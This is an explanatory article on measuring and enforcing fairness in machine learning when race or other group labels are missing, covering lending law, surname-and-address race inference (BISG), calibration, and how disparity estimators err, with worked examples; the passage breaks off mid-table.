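# Fair machine learning when group membership is unknown: inferred groups, latent-variable models and worst-case bounds

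## Why group labels are missing and what fairness is measured against

Fair machine learning is the branch of computer science and statistics that studies predictive models whose decisions or mistakes harm some groups of people more than others. Its standard methods require data on who belongs to which group, which many organisations that make decisions about people do not have. A US bank making car loans, for example, must not discriminate by race, but it generally may not ask applicants their race. If its credit model turned down Black applicants at twice the rate of white ones, the bank could not tell from its own files.

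Race is a protected attribute here, meaning a characteristic on which law or policy restricts discrimination. Its values define the protected groups. When race is missing from the data, some researchers infer it from surnames and addresses. Others fit models that look for latent groups, which nobody recorded and which the model treats as hidden variables. Still others use distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a model against the worst case consistent with the available facts.

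Measuring a disparity in past decisions is a different task from training a model that avoids one. A guess at each borrower's race can be accurate enough to estimate a gap across a hundred thousand loans but far too crude to guide how a model treats any one applicant.

### Where the labels go missing

The bank does not ask because Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, bars creditors from asking about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with some exceptions. The largest exception is for home mortgages, where the lender has to ask so that regulators can look for discrimination. A creditor may also ask to test its own compliance, but it may not use the answers to judge creditworthiness.

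Small-business lending is due to become another exception. In 2010 Congress ordered lenders to collect data on these applicants, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now requires compliance from 1 January 2028. The data will be less detailed than once planned because a May 2026 rule dropped the finer subdivisions of race and ethnicity, according to the CFPB's page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*.

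Group labels can be missing even where asking for them is allowed. A health plan may enrol members from employers' files that have no field for race, and an online service may hold only an email address and a click history. People can also decline to answer. If a mortgage applicant leaves the race question blank, a loan officer who meets the applicant in person has to record a guess based on appearance or surname, but on an online application the field stays empty. People who expect their answer to count against them have the most reason to withhold it, so those who answer are probably not representative of those who don't.

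### The legal position in late 2026

American discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a lender's policy is neutral on its face but harms one group more and has no adequate business justification. Disparate-impact claims give lenders their strongest legal reason to measure disparities, because the size of the gap is part of the case.

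The federal regulator has abandoned disparate impact for credit under ECOA. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April and effective 90 days later, deleted the regulation's reference to an "effects test" and added a sentence denying that ECOA provides for one. The Bureau argues that the employment and housing statutes contain phrases about the consequences of an action, such as "otherwise make unavailable", while ECOA does not. The old regulation had relied on committee reports from the 1970s. Opponents answered that Congress wrote "on the basis of" shortly after the Supreme Court had used those words in its founding disparate-impact case, and that a clause on punitive damages presupposes that violations can be unintentional.

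Disparate treatment remains unlawful, as does a neutral criterion that a lender designs or applies as a stand-in for race, intending to help or hurt a group. A credit-scoring system may use age as a variable under certain conditions, but no other protected characteristic. Disparate-impact liability also survives under the Fair Housing Act, where the Supreme Court recognised it in 2015, and under some state laws. Industry commenters told the CFPB that creditors would therefore still have to examine the effects of their policies, and asked it to confirm that creditors could keep estimating the make-up of their applicant pools by proxy.

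Other federal agencies have made similar changes. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. The courts may disagree with these changes, since two federal appeals courts have read ECOA to allow such claims. However, the Bureau says neither court analysed the text closely, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on theHQ question. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the Bureau's changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from one of the organisations representing them. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. A car lender in December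 2026 therefore faces little federal pressure to measure racial gaps, though a court could restore that pressure.

European law restricts the data more generally. The General Data Protection Regulation puts racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation among the "special categories" that organisations may process only on listed grounds. Sex and age are not special categories. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, added a narrow permission for providers of high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring, to process special-category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

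In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) widened that permission through a new Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems and both providers and users of other AI systems and models. In June, before the changes were adopted, the legislative tracker BILL listed Article 10(5) as deleted, with Article 4a taking over its function. According to the law firm summary Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an organisation may use sensitive data only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate, and it must secure the data, limit their re-use and delete them once it has corrected the bias. A firm that wants to repeat the check a year later may have to collect the labels again.

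Article 4a of the EU AI Act permits the collection of sensitive data but does not require anyone to provide it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Act's duties on high-risk systems have been delayed to 2027 and 2028. A European lender may therefore use sensitive data to check for bias now, although the Act does not yet require it to check.

Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York have asked for tests despite the missing labels. Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169, passed in 2021, forbids insurers to use outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate, and directs the state's insurance commissioner to write rules for each line of insurance. In a draft testing rule of September 2023, the commissioner's office proposed that life insurers estimate applicants' race from names and locations, then investigate further if approval rates differed by five percentage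 points or more. New York's Department of Financial Services issued looser guidance in July 2024, in its Circular Letter No. 7. The department expects insurers to assess their pricing and underwriting for every protected class whose membership they can determine from data they hold or reasonably infer by accepted statistical methods.

### Why deleting the attribute does not remove it

Leaving race out of a model, a common first response, does not ensure fairness, because other features carry the same information. Researchers call this redundant encoding. Suppose a town has 500 applicants from each of two groups. In the first group, 400 live in the north and 100 in the south; in the second, 100 live in the north and 400 in the south. A model that approves only applicants from the north, without using group membership, approves 80% of the first group and 20% of the second.

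Many features that are weak predictors on their own can together reveal a person's group. Suppose each of many yes-or-no features matches the person's group only 60% of the time, and the features are independent within each group. A majority vote over 11 of them identifies the group correctly about 75% of the time, and a vote over 101 does so about 98% of the time. Real features carry overlapping information, so accuracy grows more slowly, but shopping records and browsing histories contain a great many of them.

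This is where the American rule change matters most for machine learning. A training algorithm gives weight to a postcode because it helps predict repayment, even if nobody intended it as a substitute for race. A lender whose model works this way may well comply with the new Regulation B even if its approval rates differ by 60 percentage points between groups. Deleting the group attribute also removes the data needed to detect that gap.

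### The quantities

Write A for the protected attribute, X for the other features, and Y for the true outcome, with Y = 1 if the applicant would repay. Let Ŷ be the model's decision, with Ŷ = 1 for approval. The demographic disparity between groups a and b is the difference in their rates of favourable decisions:

Δ(a, b) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Demographic parity holds when Δ is zero. The definition ignores whether the people approved would repay. Equalised odds, which Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed in 2016, takes the outcome into account:

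P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for both y = 1 and y = 0

With y = 1, this requires equal true positive rates, so applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval in either group. With y = 0, it requires equal false positive rates. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates. A lender that wants to check either condition lacks the group label, and it also never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

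A separate family of goals concerns how well the model performs for each group. Let ℓ(θ; X, Y) be the loss, a number that measures how wrong a model with parameters θ is about one person. The group risk and the worst-group risk are

R_a(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; X, Y) | A = a]

R_max(θ) = max over a of R_a(θ)

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pursues neither parity nor a low R_max. It picks the θ that minimises the average loss over n training examples:

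(1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i)

The expected value of this average is Σ P(A = a) R_a(θ), so each group counts in proportion to its size. If a group makes up 5% of the data, a rise of ten percentage points in its error rate adds half a point to the average, and a drop of about 0.53 points in everyone else's error rate cancels it.

Equal treatment between groups and a low worst-group risk can conflict. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans. Group a has 800 members, of whom 480 would repay; group b has 200, of whom 80 would. The loss is 1 when the bank refuses someone who would repay or approves someone who would not, and 0 otherwise, so each group's risk is its error rate. The figures for the three models are invented.

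| Model | Approved, group a | Approved, group b | Demographic disparity | Error rate, group a | Error rate, group b | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 60% | 20% | 40 points | 10% | 30% | 14.0% |
| Equal approval rates | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 10% | 40% | 16.0% |
| Low worst-group risk | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 15% | 16% | 15.2% |

ERM has the lowest average error but refuses 50 of the 80 members of group b who would repay. The parity model removes the disparity in approval rates by approving 80 more people in group b. Of these, 30 would repay and 50 would default, so the worst-group risk rises from 30% to 40%. The model in the last row trades some accuracy on group a for far better predictions on group b, but it leaves a disparity of 20 points. A bank with perfect foresight would have the same disparity, because 60% of group a and 40% of group b would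 repay.

The right goal depends partly on what one thinks of Y. If past discrimination has lowered repayment in group b, through worse jobs or more expensive loans, then a model that predicts repayment perfectly will carry the effects of that discrimination into new lending decisions. This is the main argument for parity. The argument against it, also visible in the table, is that loans people cannot repay harm them. Worst-group risk does not avoid either problem, and with this loss it does not distinguish wrongful refusals from wrongful approvals.

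### Four states of knowledge

How much of this an organisation can measure or control depends on what it knows about group membership.

An organization may have only features, decisions and outcomes, with no information about group membership. It can still train a model. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) can protect every subgroup above some minimum size without requiring the subgroups to be specified, and latent-variable models can be used to infer groups from the data. But neither method can measure the gap between Black and white applicants, because nothing in the data links any subgroup to race.

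A noisy label, such as the loan officer's guess, is considerably more useful. Suppose two groups are equally large, the recorded label is wrong for 10% of each, and the errors are unrelated to the bank's decisions. The measured disparity is then 0.8 times the true one, so a gap of 20 percentage points appears as 16, and an analyst who knows the error rate can correct for this. Fairness constraints used in training can also allow for a stated amount of label error. Both methods need a reliable error rate, and the simple correction fails if loan officers guess differently for applicants they intend to refuse.

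More often the organisation has a proxy, an observed variable or a prediction built from observed variables that stands in for the protected attribute, and an outside dataset that links the proxy to the group. For example, census tables link surnames and neighbourhoods to race, while a bank's files link them to loan decisions. From the census tables, an analyst can estimate each applicant's membership probability, the probability between 0 and 1 that the person belongs to a given group, and use it to estimate a disparity or train a model. But neither dataset links race to decisions directly. Among applicants with the same surname and neighbourhood, the bank might approve both races equally or heavily favour one, and the two datasets would look the same either way. Without a further assumption, even unlimited data of this kind generally determine only a range for the disparity, which statisticians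 call partial identification.

True group labels for a few people, from a survey or a compliance self-test, make it possible to estimate the gap between groups directly, check the proxy and compare candidate models by group. But small samples give imprecise estimates. With 200 labelled people in each group and approval rates of 60% and 50%, the 95% margin of error on the ten-point gap is about ten points. That margin also assumes a random sample, which volunteers are not. A bank with surnames for all its applicants and true labels for 400 of them can use those labels to test the assumption its proxy relies on, provided that the 400 resemble the people who did not reply.

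## Inferring group membership from names, addresses and other features

US banks that know their applicants' names and addresses but not their race usually use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which has become the country's standard method. BISG combines public census tables on surnames and places to estimate the probability that a person belongs to a given racial group. Marc Elliott and colleagues published it in 2009 for use with health-plan records, and federal regulators relied on it in their 2013 case against the car lender Ally Financial.

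### How BISG works

The surname table gives P(r | s), the share of people with surname s who belong to racial group r, for each common surname. The latest version, in the Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census*, came out in April 2026. It lists about 156,600 surnames, each held by at least 100 people, and covers roughly 90% of the population.

The geographic table lists the number of members of each group in every census area. The analyst converts these counts into P(g | r), the share of group r's national population that lives in area g. This differs from the area's racial make-up, P(r | g). The area may be a tract, which typically has about 4,000 residents, or a smaller unit. *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (Decter-Frain, 2022) notes that postal codes already give most of the gain in accuracy, though single blocks work best.

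Bayes' rule then combines the two:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′)

where the sum runs over all groups r′. Take a surname whose bearers are 60% white and 40% Black, and a tract that holds 0.001% of the country's white population and 0.006% of its Black population. Only the ratio of the two tract shares matters, so the weight for white is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and the weight for Black is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. The probability that the person is Black is 2.4 / (0.6 + 2.4) = 0.8.

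This estimate is higher than the Black share of either the surname (40%) or the tract (56%) because both shares are well above the baseline, and the formula treats them as separate pieces of evidence. The baseline is about 17%, the Black share of Black and white Americans taken together. The tract's share comes from 2020 population figures, on which it would have about 1,900 white and 2,400 Black residents.

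The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) gives an example using the surname Smith and, for simplicity, a whole state as the area. In the 2000 census, 22.2% of people called Smith were Black. California has 6.0% of the country's Black adults but 7.9% of its white adults, so the probability that a Smith living there is Black falls to 16.6%. The probability that they are Hispanic rises from 1.6% to 5.4%, because 28% of the country's Hispanic adults live in California.

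Surnames and addresses are useful for different groups. When the CFPB tested the method on mortgage applicants who had reported their race, predictions from surname alone had a correlation of 0.81 with being Asian and 0.78 with being Hispanic, but only 0.40 with being Black. For Black applicants, the correlation was 0.58 using geography alone and 0.70 using both.

First names help to separate Black and white people who share a surname. In 2018 Ioan Voicu added them to the formula, creating Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG):

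P(r | s, f, g) ∝ P(r | s) P(f | r) P(g | r)

Here P(f | r) is the share of group r with first name f, and the analyst rescales the results to sum to one. If the person in the example has a first name that is twice as common among white people as among Black people, the weight for white doubles to 1.2 and the probability of being Black drops from 0.8 to 0.67. The 2020 census was the first to provide a public table of common first names by race. Before its release, most analysts used surnames alone.

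### When relatives live near each other

BISG assumes that surname (s) and place of residence (g) are conditionally independent given race (r), so P(g | r, s) = P(g | r). This means that among people of the same race, surname carries no information about where someone lives. BIFSG extends the assumption to first names.

Families violate this assumption. Suppose 20 people with that surname live in the example tract, all from one white family. BISG gives each of them a 0.8 probability of being Black, so an analyst who adds up the probabilities will count 16 of them as Black when none are. National origin also violates the assumption, because the census categories are broad. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, point out that Korean surnames are common in Fort Lee, New Jersey, while across the river in Manhattan an Asian surname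 is much more likely to be Chinese.

To see how much this matters, Greengard and Gelman built BISG from Florida's voter file, which records the race that voters report, and tested it on the same voters. All the inputs were exact, so any error came from the independence assumption. The statewide totals were within about 2% of the truth for every group, but the county totals were much less accurate. The method undercounted Hispanic voters in 88% of counties, and by at least a quarter in nearly half of all counties. Overcounts in the remaining counties cancelled out these errors in the state total, so an analyst who checks a proxy only against a state's overall make-up would miss them.

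Their repair uses raking, an old technique for making a table agree with known totals. They scale the estimates for each race to match the state total, then scale the estimates for each combination of surname and county to match the actual number of voters, and repeat until both sets of totals fit. In Florida this cut the average error from 10% to 4%. The method requires knowing how many people with each surname live in each place. Voter files contain this information, but a bank has it only for its own customers.

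*ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) found a seemingly milder violation in Florida and North Carolina. The paper converted names into embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar names close together. Within a racial group, differences between counties explained at most 0.61% of the variation in these embeddings beyond what chance would produce. The two results are compatible because a dependence that is weak on average can still badly distort estimates for a small group in a small county.

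### Missing names and faulty counts

About one American in ten has a surname too rare for the census table. The CFPB dropped such people from its test, which removed 12% of 216,798 mortgage applications. Other analysts keep them and infer their group from geography alone. Both choices affect some groups more than others, because immigrant communities have many surnames that are individually rare. Dasanaike and Imai (2026) report in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* that 16–18% of Asian voters in North Carolina and Florida had an unlisted surname, compared with 6–11% of white voters.

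They handled unlisted surnames by training a neural network to predict a surname's racial make-up from its embedding, so that the prediction for an unlisted name draws on similar listed ones. Another version used the full name and was trained on data from two million voters in four other Southern states. For North Carolinians with unlisted surnames, the average error in the estimated Hispanic share of a tract was 12.2 percentage points with standard BISG, 9.6 with the surname network and 3.0 with the full-name version. Across all voters, the full-name version reduced the error only from 4.5 points to 4.0, because most surnames are on the list.

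The errors for unlisted names also varied with income. Dasanaike and Imai found that standard BISG was least accurate for white voters in the poorest tracts and for Black and Hispanic voters in the richest. The pattern was considerably weaker with the full-name network. This matters to lenders because income also affects who gets a loan.

Census population counts are also often too low for minority groups, as *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes. The worst errors come from recorded zeros. If the census shows no Black residents in a block, BISG gives everyone there a zero probability of being Black, whatever their name. The Census Bureau also adds noise to block counts to protect privacy. Partly for that reason, 1.1% of the Florida voters whom Chasalow and colleagues sampled lived in blocks with an official population of zero, so the analysts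 had to use counts from the surrounding tract for them.

In 2022 Imai, Olivella and Rosenman published a version of BISG that allows for error in the census data and adds names from the voter files of six Southern states. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) uses it to infer the race of voters in Los Angeles, because California does not record race when people register to vote.

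Outside the United States, there is often no table linking names to groups. Chasalow and colleagues instead use lists of typical names, which a language model can write, to sort all names into clusters. They then use the group makeup of different areas to work out what share of each group falls in each cluster. Suppose one area is 90% group a and 10% group b, another is half and half, and one cluster covers 14% of residents in the first area and 30% in the second. The only rates that fit both areas are 10% of group a and 50% of group b. With many areas, the same calculation becomes a regression.

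In Florida and North Carolina, the method that used a language model's surname lists nearly matched standard BISG for white voters but did worse for Black and Asian voters. For example, the model put "Lee" on its Asian list, although most Florida voters called Lee are white or Black. Only 17% of the voters whose surname was on that list were Asian.

### Classifiers trained on other features

An organisation that knows the race of some people can train a classifier on their data and use it to infer the race of the rest. Health researchers can often do this because many patient records include race. Greengard and Gelman describe one result, Medicare BISG, as relaxing the independence assumption by feeding further demographic features into a logistic regression. Other researchers have trained neural networks on the sequence of letters in a name. Lee and Velez inferred the race of elected officials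 by combining BISG with a neural network trained on public photographs. A photograph may be better evidence of how others see a person than of how that person identifies.

How well these classifiers perform depends on who was in the training data. Dasanaike and Imai's full-name network showed smaller gains for Hispanic voters in Florida, who make up a larger share of the electorate there than in the four states used to train it.

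### Accuracy by group

The largest group dominates any overall accuracy figure. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, applied BIFSG to 1.85 million North Carolina voters and labelled each with the most probable group. The labels were right for 81% of voters, but their counts show how unevenly the mistakes fell:

| Group | Share of voters | Share of labels | Members who got the right label | Labels that were right |
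|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 66.9% | 70.6% | 91% | 86% |
| Black | 23.4% | 20.5% | 65% | 74% |
| Hispanic | 5.1% | 5.4% | 79% | 74% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 1.4% | 57% | 67% |
| Other | 3.0% | 2.0% | 13% | 20% |

The 74% in the last column is the share of voters labelled Black who are Black. The method labelled only 65% of Black voters correctly, and it labelled 32% of them white. Xin and colleagues nevertheless report the column as accuracy and describe its figures for white and Black voters as relatively high.

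The method hardly works for very small groups. Of the 190,435 mortgage applicants in the CFPB's test, it assigned 21 a probability of 50% or more of being American Indian or Alaska Native, and three of those 21 had reported that they were.

### What happens when probabilities become labels

Many analysts turn probabilities into labels because standard software requires one group per person. They either pick the most probable group or set a cut-off. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) defines a cut-off rule that labels a person only if one group's probability exceeds the cut-off and drops everyone else from the analysis.

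Suppose group b makes up 30% of every area and names carry no information about group membership. Everyone then has a 0.3 probability of belonging to b. A cut-off of 0.5 labels everyone as a, so the majority gets 100% of the labels despite being 70% of the population. Averaging the probabilities instead gives the correct share for b, 30%.

Inferred labels can match the true group totals and still be wrong for many individuals. Chen and colleagues describe two neighbourhoods of 100 people each, one with 70 members of group a and 30 of group b, the other with the numbers reversed. A 0.5 cut-off gives everyone the label of their neighbourhood's majority. Each group receives the correct total of 100 labels, but 30 of those labels are wrong.

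The same distortion appears in real data. Chasalow and colleagues found that assigning each Florida voter to their most probable group overstated the white share of voters by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities instead understated the white share by only 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8.

A stricter cut-off makes the remaining labels more reliable but leaves more people unlabelled. With an 80% cut-off, the CFPB would have counted 8,314 Hispanic mortgage applicants, a quarter fewer than the 11,073 who reported being Hispanic. Its tables imply that 88% of white applicants would have been labelled correctly, but only 39% of Black applicants. Those Black applicants are probably not typical of Black applicants overall. Black and white Americans share so many surnames that a Black applicant generally has to live in a heavily Black area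 to reach 80%, and Black applicants who live elsewhere may well differ in income and credit history. The CFPB therefore used the probabilities themselves instead of a cut-off.

### Accuracy is not calibration

Membership probabilities are calibrated if they match actual frequencies, so that 70% of the people given a probability of 0.7 belong to the group. In the example where group b is 30% of every area, giving everyone a probability of 0.3 is calibrated, but it does not help tell who belongs to b.

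A proxy can also be accurate but poorly calibrated. Suppose it assigns 1,000 people a 0.99 probability of belonging to a group, and 900 of them do. Labelling all of them as members is right 90% of the time, but adding up the probabilities gives 990 members, 90 too many. Calibration therefore matters more than accuracy for counting groups, but acting on individual guesses requires accuracy as well.

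Calibration also depends on the population. When the CFPB added up the probabilities in its mortgage data, it estimated 14,262 Black applicants, 20% more than the 11,871 who reported being Black. This is probably because BISG takes its base rates from the whole population, and Black adults were under-represented among mortgage applicants. The error varied with the estimated probability. Among applicants with a probability between 20% and 30%, the method predicted 1,207 Black applicants and there were 906; above 90%, it predicted 3,548 and there were 3,408. A proxy that works well on voters may therefore be poorly calibrated for a lender whose customers are richer, younger or more often white than their neighbours.

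Good calibration overall can hide errors in opposite directions among smaller groups of people, such as rich and poor applicants.

### Is inferring race an intrusion?

If a bank infers race from the surname of an applicant who left the question blank, the applicant loses the choice not to disclose it. The guess could leak, an employee could use it to discriminate, and it may not match how the applicant identifies. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, note growing concern about inference without consent and accept that a highly accurate proxy would reveal private information.

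The main reply is that discrimination is hard to stop if nobody measures it. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Ethics and Empathy in Using Imputation to Disaggregate Data for Racial Equity* (2021), a case study on credit bureau records, warns that failing to break data down by race can considerably harm people of colour, but that inferring race carelessly risks the same harm or worse. It recommends checking for racial bias and inaccuracy in the source data, the method and the finished estimates.

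The public totals used in BISG do not identify any specific individuals, as the Census Bureau states. Defenders of BISG can point out that it draws only on these totals, but the Bureau's statement does not cover the file a bank creates when it applies them to named customers.

Zhu and colleagues propose using deliberately weak proxies. If three proxies make independent mistakes, an analyst can work out how often each is wrong from the pattern of agreement among them, then use these error rates to correct the measured disparity. Their test on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, used proxies that were only about 69% accurate.

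The protection is limited. If three independent yes-or-no guesses are each right 69% of the time, their majority vote is right 77% of the time, and anyone who has the names can run a stronger proxy. Proxies with independent mistakes are also hard to find, since those built from the same surnames will tend to fail on the same people.

The objection is strongest when an organisation keeps its guess about each person or acts on it. To estimate a gap between groups, an analyst needs only sums, and can delete the individual probabilities after adding them up. Training a model with inferred race requires a guess for each person in the training data, although the finished model need not use race when it scores new applicants.

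## Estimating a disparity from inferred groups

To estimate the disparity between groups, a bank with a membership probability for each borrower has to combine those probabilities with its lending decisions. Two common methods of doing this can give estimates of 18 and 46 percentage points from the same loan file when the true gap is 10.

The CFPB and the US Department of Justice relied on BISG in the Ally case of December 2013, when they ordered the car lender to pay $98 million over racial gaps in its loan pricing, $80 million of it to borrowers. Similar cases against the finance arms of Honda and Toyota followed in 2015 and 2016. A 2014 study prepared for a lenders' trade association found that BISG exaggerated gaps in mortgage lending, where lenders do record race, and Republican staff of a House committee called the method "junk science". Chen and colleagues investigated why BISG exaggerated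 the gaps and whether such estimates are always too high.

### Counting labels and adding up probabilities

To compute the thresholded estimator, the analyst labels people by the cut-off rule described earlier, with a cut-off of at least one half. The analyst then subtracts the approval rate among people labelled b from the rate among people labelled a.

The weighted estimator divides each person between the groups. A borrower with a 0.7 probability of belonging to a counts as 0.7 of a member of a and 0.3 of a member of b. The estimated approval rate for group u is

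μ_W(u) = Σ P(A_i = u | Z_i) Ŷ_i / Σ P(A_i = u | Z_i)

where Z_i stands for borrower i's proxy variables, such as surname and address, and both sums run over all borrowers. (The formula in the posted paper has the specific group a on the right-hand side where the general group u belongs. Taken literally, it would give both groups the same approval rate.)

Chen and colleagues compare the estimators on their two mirror-image neighbourhoods, of which one is rich and the other poor. The only proxy is the neighbourhood itself. They consider two lenders:

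| Neighbourhood | Members of a | Members of b | First lender approves | Second lender approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 70 | 30 | 100% of a, 100% of b | 70% of a, 80% of b |
| Poor | 30 | 70 | 0% of a, 0% of b | 20% of a, 30% of b |

The first lender approves 70 of the 100 members of a and 30 of the 100 members of b, so the true disparity is 40 points. A cut-off of 0.5 assigns everyone in the rich neighbourhood to a and everyone in the poor one to b, which gives an estimated disparity of 100 points. The weighted estimator estimates the approval rate as 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 0% = 70% for a and 30% for b, which gives the correct disparity of 40 points.

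The second lender favours group b within each neighbourhood but still approves far more people in the rich one. It approves 49 + 6 = 55 members of a and 24 + 21 = 45 members of b, a disparity of 10 points. In the rich neighbourhood 73 people get loans, compared with 27 in the poor one, so the thresholded estimate is 46 points. The weighted rates are 0.7 × 73% + 0.3 × 27% = 59.2% for a and 40.8% for b, so this time the weighted estimate is also too high, at 18.4 points.

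### Which way each estimate errs

The weighted estimator fails for the second lender because neighbours from different groups have different chances of approval. With enough borrowers, the weighted rate for group u approaches

E[P(A = u | Z) E(Ŷ | Z)] / P(A = u)

The true rate has the same denominator, but its numerator is the average of the product of membership and approval:

E[E(1{A = u} Ŷ | Z)] / P(A = u)

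Here 1{A = u} equals 1 for members of u and 0 for everyone else. The average of a product minus the product of the averages is a covariance, so subtracting the true rate from the weighted one leaves

μ_W(u) − μ(u) = −E[Cov(1{A = u}, Ŷ | Z)] / P(A = u)

With two groups, if a share p of a neighbourhood belongs to a and the approval rate there is d higher for a than for b, the covariance for group a is p(1 − p)d. For the second lender it is 0.7 × 0.3 × (−0.10) = −0.021 in both neighbourhoods. Dividing by a's population share of one half and reversing the sign gives an error of +4.2 points for a. The error for b is −4.2 points, so the estimated disparity is 8.4 points too large.

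The weighted estimate is therefore too high when the disadvantaged group does better than its neighbours and too low when it does worse. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) shows that the estimate always understates the disparity if one group has the higher rate at every combination of surname and place. A sharper proxy reduces the error, because p(1 − p) falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

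The thresholded estimator has two sources of error, which can pull in opposite directions. It counts members of b who live in the rich neighbourhood as members of a, and members of a in the poor neighbourhood as members of b. If the rich neighbourhood gets more loans, these mistakes raise the estimated rate for a and lower the one for b. But if a does better than b among neighbours, mixing the groups under one label narrows the gap. Two further lenders, invented for the same neighbourhoods, show both results:

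| Lending policy | True disparity | Thresholded | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and no one in the poor one | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Favours b by 10 points in each neighbourhood | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| Favours a by 10 points in each (80% against 70%, 30% against 20%) | 30 | 54 | 21.6 |
| Approves 60% of a and 40% of b in both neighbourhoods | 20 | 8 | 3.2 |

American mortgage lending resembles the third row. Chen and colleagues used about 17 million applications from 2011 and 2012 to compare each estimate with the disparity calculated from applicants' reported race. The public file omits surnames, so they inferred race from the racial make-up of the census tract alone. The thresholded estimator overstated the gap between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and the overstatement grew with a higher cut-off. The weighted estimator understated the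 gap, because most people lived in tracts where white applicants had a higher approval rate than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

The thresholded estimate was wrong mainly because it put approval rates for the minority groups too low. Black and Hispanic applicants in tracts dominated by their own group were approved less often than those who lived elsewhere, and a high cut-off keeps only the former. A cut-off of 0.9 left 63% of all applicants without a label, compared with 6.5% at 0.5. The error was smaller at 0.5 because two opposing errors partly cancelled, which might not happen in another lender's data, so the smaller error is not a reason to prefer that cut-off. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who live in more mixed areas, the thresholded estimate could be too high or too low, and the weighted estimate had a very small error.

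Tract make-up is a cruder proxy than BISG, which also uses surnames, so the errors would probably be smaller with BISG, but they would not vanish. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) cites a comparison by Greenwald and colleagues on small-business loans. Weighting by BISG probabilities gave a gap in approval rates of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points when race was inferred from images.

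The weighted estimator is safe in one case, when an algorithm makes the decisions and the proxy includes every feature the algorithm uses. People with the same Z then get the same decision whatever their race, so the covariance is zero. Chen and colleagues simulated such a case, in which approvals depended only on income and income was the proxy. For a real credit model, the analyst would need to know how race varies with all the model's inputs together, but census tables do not link race to credit scores.

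### Regression on an inferred label

Auditors often prefer a regression because it can adjust for factors, such as age, that an insurer may lawfully use. They label each customer with the most probable race and treat that label as the customer's true race. Xin and colleagues show that the coefficient on each label is then an average of the true group effects, weighted by the actual racial make-up of the people given that label.

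Suppose an insurer has 800 white customers who pay an average of $100 a month and 200 Black customers who pay an average of $110. The proxy mislabels 40 people in each group, so it is right for 92% of customers. The label "Black" covers 160 Black and 40 white customers, and the label "white" covers 760 white and 40 Black customers. If the mislabelled people pay the same on average as the rest of their own group, the average price is $108 under the label "Black" and $100.50 under the label "white". The regression gives a gap of $7.50, when the true gap is $10.

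The missing quarter equals the share of wrong labels in one category (20%) plus the share in the other (5%). Zhu and colleagues derive this relation for approval rates, assuming that labelling errors are unrelated to the decision within each group. The error is proportional to the true gap, so a proxy understates larger gaps by more. At these error rates, a six-point gap in approvals would be measured as 4.5 points and fall below the five-point trigger in Colorado's draft insurance test.

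Such errors can also lead a firm to choose the wrong model. Using labels inferred from surnames in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, Zhu and colleagues measured a disparity of about 2 points for models whose true disparity exceeded 10. The same labels made random forests look fairer than decision trees, when the reverse was true.

The estimated gap can grow when labelling errors are correlated with price. Suppose the customers, the average price for each group and the number of errors stay the same, but the 40 mislabelled white customers live in mostly Black neighbourhoods and pay $119, while the 40 mislabelled Black customers live in mostly white neighbourhoods and pay $98. The other white customers then pay $99 and the other Black customers $113. People labelled Black now pay an average of $114.20 and people labelled white $98.95, so the regression estimates a gap of $15.25.

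Xin and colleagues observed both effects among the 1.85 million North Carolina voters on whom they had tested BIFSG. They gave each voter the average car insurance premium for that person's ZIP code, age and sex, always for the same car and a driver with a clean record and good credit. The table shows how much more each group paid per month than white voters:

| Group | By reported race | Mixing of groups alone | By inferred label |
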